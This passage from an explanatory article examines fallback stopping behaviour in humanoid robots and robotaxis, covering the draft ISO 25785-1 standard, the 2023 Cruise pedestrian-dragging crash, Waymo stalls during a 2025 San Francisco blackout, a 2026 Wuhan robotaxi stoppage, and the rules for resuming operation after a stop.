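
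| Remedy | If the main computer fails | If the battery fails | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting down | Works if another controller can do it | Works only if the robot is already seated | Takes time |
| Separate safety computer | Works if it shares no faulty part | Cannot move the legs without backup power | Can fail itself |
| Fall zone | Works if people are already outside | Works if people are already outside | Takes up floor space |
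| Wide wheeled base | Robot stays upright | Robot stays upright | Cannot climb stairs |

A robot with a heavy wheeled base and a low-mounted battery stays upright when power is cut, so it can use an ordinary emergency stop. Brooks expects that within 15 years most robots called humanoids will have wheels instead of feet. Wheels seem the better engineering choice for a flat warehouse floor. Legs are easier to justify on stairs and rough ground, though falls are also more likely there.

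### ISO 25785-1 and the dispute over strictness

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots as well as wheeled ones that balance. Because the definition is based on stability, the standard does not have to define a humanoid. Carole Franklin of the US trade group A3, who works on the standard, told a conference on humanoids that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels, ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026.

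*ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a project page from the British standards body BSI, describes the gap in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for personal care robots does not cover factories. The new standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will not cover robots in homes or robots that people ride, wear or steer by remote control. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

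ISO approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028. By September 2026 the draft was in committee review, and ISO's member countries had not yet voted on it. European standards bodies are adopting it in parallel, and *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), links it to the EU Machinery Regulation.

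The drafters disagree about how strict to be, and The Information's *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids* reports a rift among roboticists over the same question. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a company in the working group, calls avoiding overly prescriptive rules a central challenge. It wants the standard to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Prather and Keller, writing for the separate IEEE group, want future standards to set numerical targets and specify how to validate the control, sensing and motion planning directly. They argue that general demands for "safe" operation are of little use for machines this complex.

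Novanta has a point, because a rule requiring an upright stance would exclude robots that sit down, and sitting may be safer. But a standard based on outcomes needs agreed ways to measure them. Otherwise, a manufacturer could present a figure like the simulated 99.4% as proof of a safe stop.

Manufacturers also play a large part in drafting the standard. In May, Tech Briefs (2025) listed employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility among the three leaders of the US delegation. These employees know the machines best, but their companies would also bear the cost of strict rules. At the same event, Agility's chief product officer, Melonee Wise, said that the industry lacked even a basic emergency stop button that halts a humanoid. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, several months before the standard is due.

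## Robotaxis whose fallback was to pull over or stop

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, stays upright when it loses power, unlike a walking robot, and can stand still for hours with its brakes on. The danger of stopping depends on where the car is and who is nearby. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then automatically pulled over with her trapped underneath. In the same city in December 2025, and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, many robotaxis stopped at about the same time and blocked roads.

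### The minimal risk manoeuvre

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic fallback that ends in a standstill. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 possible triggers. Many are failures, such as a collision, a broken sensor, a software error or a lost radio connection. The manoeuvre also starts when the car reaches the limits of its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for). Other triggers are events that the designers did not foresee or did not take into account.

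The car may stop in its traffic lane or on the shoulder. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, which the industry body SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The European Union's definition of the stopping manoeuvre refers to stopping in a "safe condition". Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, avoid the word "safe" because a stopped car may still pose more risk than people accept. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the SAE document expressly excludes safety from its scope. At best, "minimal" means less risky than the car's other options at that moment, which may all be bad.

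Brettin and colleagues also argue that braking without regard to the surroundings does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car happens to stop in a good place. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. Under their assumptions, this fallback was unsafe.

A car can have several fallbacks for different faults. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, used five "degraded states".

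| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Fault that could impair driving | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers away from places such as intersections |
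| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

The more of its driving system the car loses, the sooner it stops and the fewer places it can stop. Cruise had a separate procedure for collisions. The software estimated how severe the impact was, partly from what the car had hit and on which side, and then chose how to stop.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan crossed an intersection side by side. On the far side, a woman crossing against the signal had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

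The timings below come mainly from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) commissioned the analysis and published it with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking, at 19.1 mph |
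| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers another fallback |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car pulled over because its software misjudged the impact. The software inferred where the car had been hit from the positions of objects it had been tracking just before. At that moment, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. For a side collision of this kind, the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.

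The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected its position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though the software had misidentified the type of collision.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her body resisted the movement, and one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a vehicle fault and stopped the car, without recognizing that a person was underneath. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

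Exponent describes this last response as an immediate stop. Koopman points out that it matches the gradual stop of degraded state 4, and it took three seconds. In its first stop, the car had slowed at an average of 0.44 g. At that rate, stopping from 7.7 mph, or 3.4 metres a second, would have taken

3.4 ÷ (0.44 × 9.81) ≈ 0.8 seconds.

Under the rules for factory robots, a machine that has made an emergency stop stays stopped until a person resets it. The Cruise car started again after 0.05 seconds, before anyone could have assessed the situation. Remote staff in Arizona connected partway through the manoeuvre. According to notes a Cruise employee took later, one of the remote staff saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

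### Koopman's analysis and the commissioned reports

Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It allows 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

Exponent also says that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact. If the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, it would have had

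2.9 − 0.78 ≈ 2.1 seconds

to detect the danger and command the brakes.

Koopman argues that the car could have stopped in time by responding immediately when the woman entered its lane. That is true only in theory, because she landed there 0.78 seconds before impact, which left no time for processing. It is more reasonable to expect the car to have reacted to the crash in the next lane. About two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for them were already consistent with a collision. The software used these predictions to check whether either would enter the car's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

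Koopman also criticizes the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was walking through its lane. The software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

Exponent and Koopman disagree less about the second movement. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. It identifies the car's misclassification of the collision as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman thinks correcting these errors is not enough, because maps and sensors will always have some. He argues that before a car moves after a collision, it should locate every nearby person, including anyone underneath it, and wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, so the wait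 would have been short.

Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. This is plausible, but neither commissioned report establishes it. Both reports are limited as evidence. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the published version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Quinn Emanuel did not interview regulators or assess the safety of the cars.

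Cruise's handling of the crash also had serious consequences. In its first meetings with regulators, the company played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but its staff did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections disrupted some of the meetings. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation. Cruise changed the software and recalled 950 cars.

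### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across about a third of the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person before it crosses. The company introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It is a form of remote assistance, in which a person advises the car while its automatic system keeps driving, unlike remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes.

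Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble during the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending many more requests for confirmation than usual, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections until someone answered.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. In a hypothetical example where the cars send 30 requests a minute and staff can answer 20, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and each new request waits behind all the unanswered ones before it.

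| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 30 minutes |

Raising the staff's capacity to 30 answers a minute after half an hour would stop the queue from growing, but 300 cars would still be waiting. If requests instead fell to 10 a minute, clearing the backlog would take another half hour. The example exaggerates the effect of a long surge, since a waiting car sends no new requests. But a surge of this size doesn't require a dramatic change in the cars' behaviour. With 800 cars, staff receive 10 requests a minute if each car sends one every 80 minutes, and about 30 if a blackout shortens that interval to 27 minutes.

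Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The city received the most reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m. This fits a backlog that took time to clear, but the cars also had to drive through congested streets to park or return to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary reasons such as congestion, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections successfully, according to the company. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company's own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

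Waymo's representative told the Commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Firefighters had to move a third from in front of the substation where the fire had started. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount, because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

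Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The blackout had therefore overloaded both the assistance the cars needed to continue and the phone line for getting them out of the way.

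Six months earlier, during another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

### Changes after the blackout

Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager explains that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase.

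The change shortens the queue by removing a human check during the kind of event that caused the surge. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that cars do not need that check, but a person had confirmed an unknown number of them. The change also does not help if, for example, an earthquake leaves hundreds of cars facing damaged roads that they cannot interpret. KQED reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough when cars need help at different times.

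San Francisco wants the state to require companies to scale their emergency plans to the size of their fleets and test them in exercises with local agencies. It also wants access to data on where cars stop and for how long. AB 1777, a California law from 2024, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. A faster answer helps only if that person can move the car, and the fire department told city supervisors in March 2026 that remote operators sometimes could not, leaving firefighters to move it themselves.

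The city's emergency and fire departments also recommended feeding their "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software. Such a link would not rely on anyone answering the phone, but Waymo did not commit to it at the hearing.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), the first reports came at 8:57 p.m., and the company's fleet in the city had more than 1,000 cars.

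Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer as saying that at least 100 cars were affected. The total may have been higher. Financial News (2026) quotes an officer who put the number at around 100 in one police jurisdiction, and ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) mentions social media reports of hundreds of cars.

Passengers could open the doors with an emergency button, but some were afraid to get out. Newswav's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that some passengers were stranded for hours, including one on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some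 of the robotaxis. Police reported no injuries.

On 1 April, the police blamed a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. Two other accounts, neither of them an official finding, suggest a communication problem. The officer quoted by Financial News said the cars' signals had cut off simultaneously, and EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service mentioned network abnormalities.

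If the cars lost contact with a central system, each may have responded as designed. Kröger and Brettin list a lost radio connection as one reason for a minimal risk manoeuvre, and ChinaEVHome reports that the authorities thought the cars had probably entered such a fallback. A rule that stops the car when it loses the signal is fail-safe in the same sense as the valve circuit at Fukushima, which signalled the cooling valves to close when it lost power. Both rules work better for an isolated fault than for an event that affects everything at once.

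A lost connection alone would not explain why the cars stopped in their lanes. A robotaxi should be able to reach the side of the road without outside help, if there is room. Either the failure also affected the cars' own driving systems, or the fallback did not use those systems, or there was nowhere to pull over.

### Why a hundred stopped cars are worse than one

Traffic can usually get round a single robotaxi stopped in a lane while a crew drives out to collect it. The problem stays small if a hundred cars stop on different days, but if they all stop on the same evening, they need the same crews at once.

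Suppose a company has ten crews, and each needs half an hour to reach and remove a car. If the cars stop on different days, each blocks a lane for half an hour, and together they block lanes for

100 × 0.5 = 50 hours.

If all 100 stop at once, the crews remove ten every half hour. The first ten stand in the road for half an hour and the last ten for five hours. The total is

10 × (0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + … + 5) = 275 hours,

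or five and a half times as much. If the chance that another vehicle hits a stopped car is proportional to how long it stands there, the expected number of collisions is also five and a half times as high. That assumes crews can still drive through the city at normal speed, which is unlikely when the stopped cars have caused traffic jams.

Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco blackout, so someone might have to free particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is poorly suited to this. Two cars stopped side by side can also close a road that either alone would have left partly open.

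Adding more cars does not provide redundancy against these stops, because the cars share software, communication links and support staff, and a common-cause failure in any of these can affect cars across a city. A company could limit the effect by updating cars in batches, dividing them between independent servers and enabling them to pull over without a connection. It could also keep reserve staff for surges, though that is expensive if they have little to do on most days.

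### Staying in lane, pulling over or continuing slowly

Stopping in lane requires the least from a damaged car. It is most dangerous on fast roads, as the following driver's stopping distance shows. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 35 metres to stop. At 110 kilometres an hour, the same driver needs

30.6 × 1.5 + 30.6² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 113 metres.

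Kröger and Brettin give high priority to moving a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. There is more time to decide on city streets, where traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles.

The shoulder is usually the safest place on a motorway. Once a car is there, returning it to fast traffic may be riskier than leaving it there, even if the original fault has gone. But to pull over, the car must be able to steer and detect what is around it. That detection is least reliable after a collision, and in the Cruise crash, the pullover that was supposed to reduce risk caused further injury.

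A car can also continue at reduced speed to an exit, car park or workshop, which engineers call limping. This suits a car that has lost a backup component, such as a second power supply, but can still drive. But the fault may get worse on the way and leave the car somewhere more dangerous. If a remote operator is helping, the connection may also fail.

| Option | What the car must still be able to do | Main danger |
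|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brake | Other vehicles run into it, and the road is blocked |
| Pull over | Brake, steer and detect people and vehicles nearby | It hits or drags someone it has not detected |
| Continue slowly | Drive reliably for several minutes | The fault gets worse in moving traffic |

No single order of preference among fallbacks works in every case. If a person may be under the car, it should clearly stay put. If the car has only lost its connection on an elevated motorway, it should usually keep going until it can leave the traffic lanes. The right choice depends on both the fault and the road, so the software has to diagnose the fault correctly first.

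Kröger and Brettin also suggest that route planning may need to exclude roads where the only possible fallback would leave the car in an unacceptable position. Applied strictly, this could rule out bridges, tunnels and elevated roads without shoulders, unless the car could reliably limp to the end of them.

### Rules for moving again

EU law lets a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks or an operator on board or at a remote station have confirmed that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, is stricter and always requires a person to be involved before the car resumes operation.

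National rules differ in what that person may do. In Germany, a remote supervisor reviews the manoeuvres that the car proposes and can suggest another. In Switzerland, if the car cannot leave by itself, a driver has to move it on site. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements in European, US or international rules for returning a stopped car to traffic, and no requirements at all for removing a car whose fault remains.

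These rules might not have prevented the second movement in the Cruise crash even if they had applied in California, because they cover a car that has completed its minimal risk manoeuvre. The Cruise car had stopped only for an instant, then started to pull over to reach the minimal risk condition. Koopman's proposal that a car wait for remote staff after a collision would cover this case.

Requiring a person's approval every time, as the ISO standard does, can create the same kind of queue as in the San Francisco blackout. If 100 cars stop together and five operators need three minutes to check each one, the last car waits

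100 ÷ 5 × 3 = 60 minutes.

Hurrying the operators would be risky. According to Kröger and Brettin, an operator may have to switch from monotonous monitoring to a demanding decision within moments, relying mostly on data from the car that has just failed. Both leaving the car stopped and moving it may also carry an unacceptable risk.

A rule could instead depend on why the car stopped. Collisions rarely happen to many robotaxis at once, so requiring a person's approval after each one would seldom create a queue. A dark traffic light or a lost connection can stop a whole fleet, and the car may be able to confirm for itself that the problem has passed. In those cases, the EU's option of relying on self-checks makes more sense, provided the checks do not depend on the server or network that failed.
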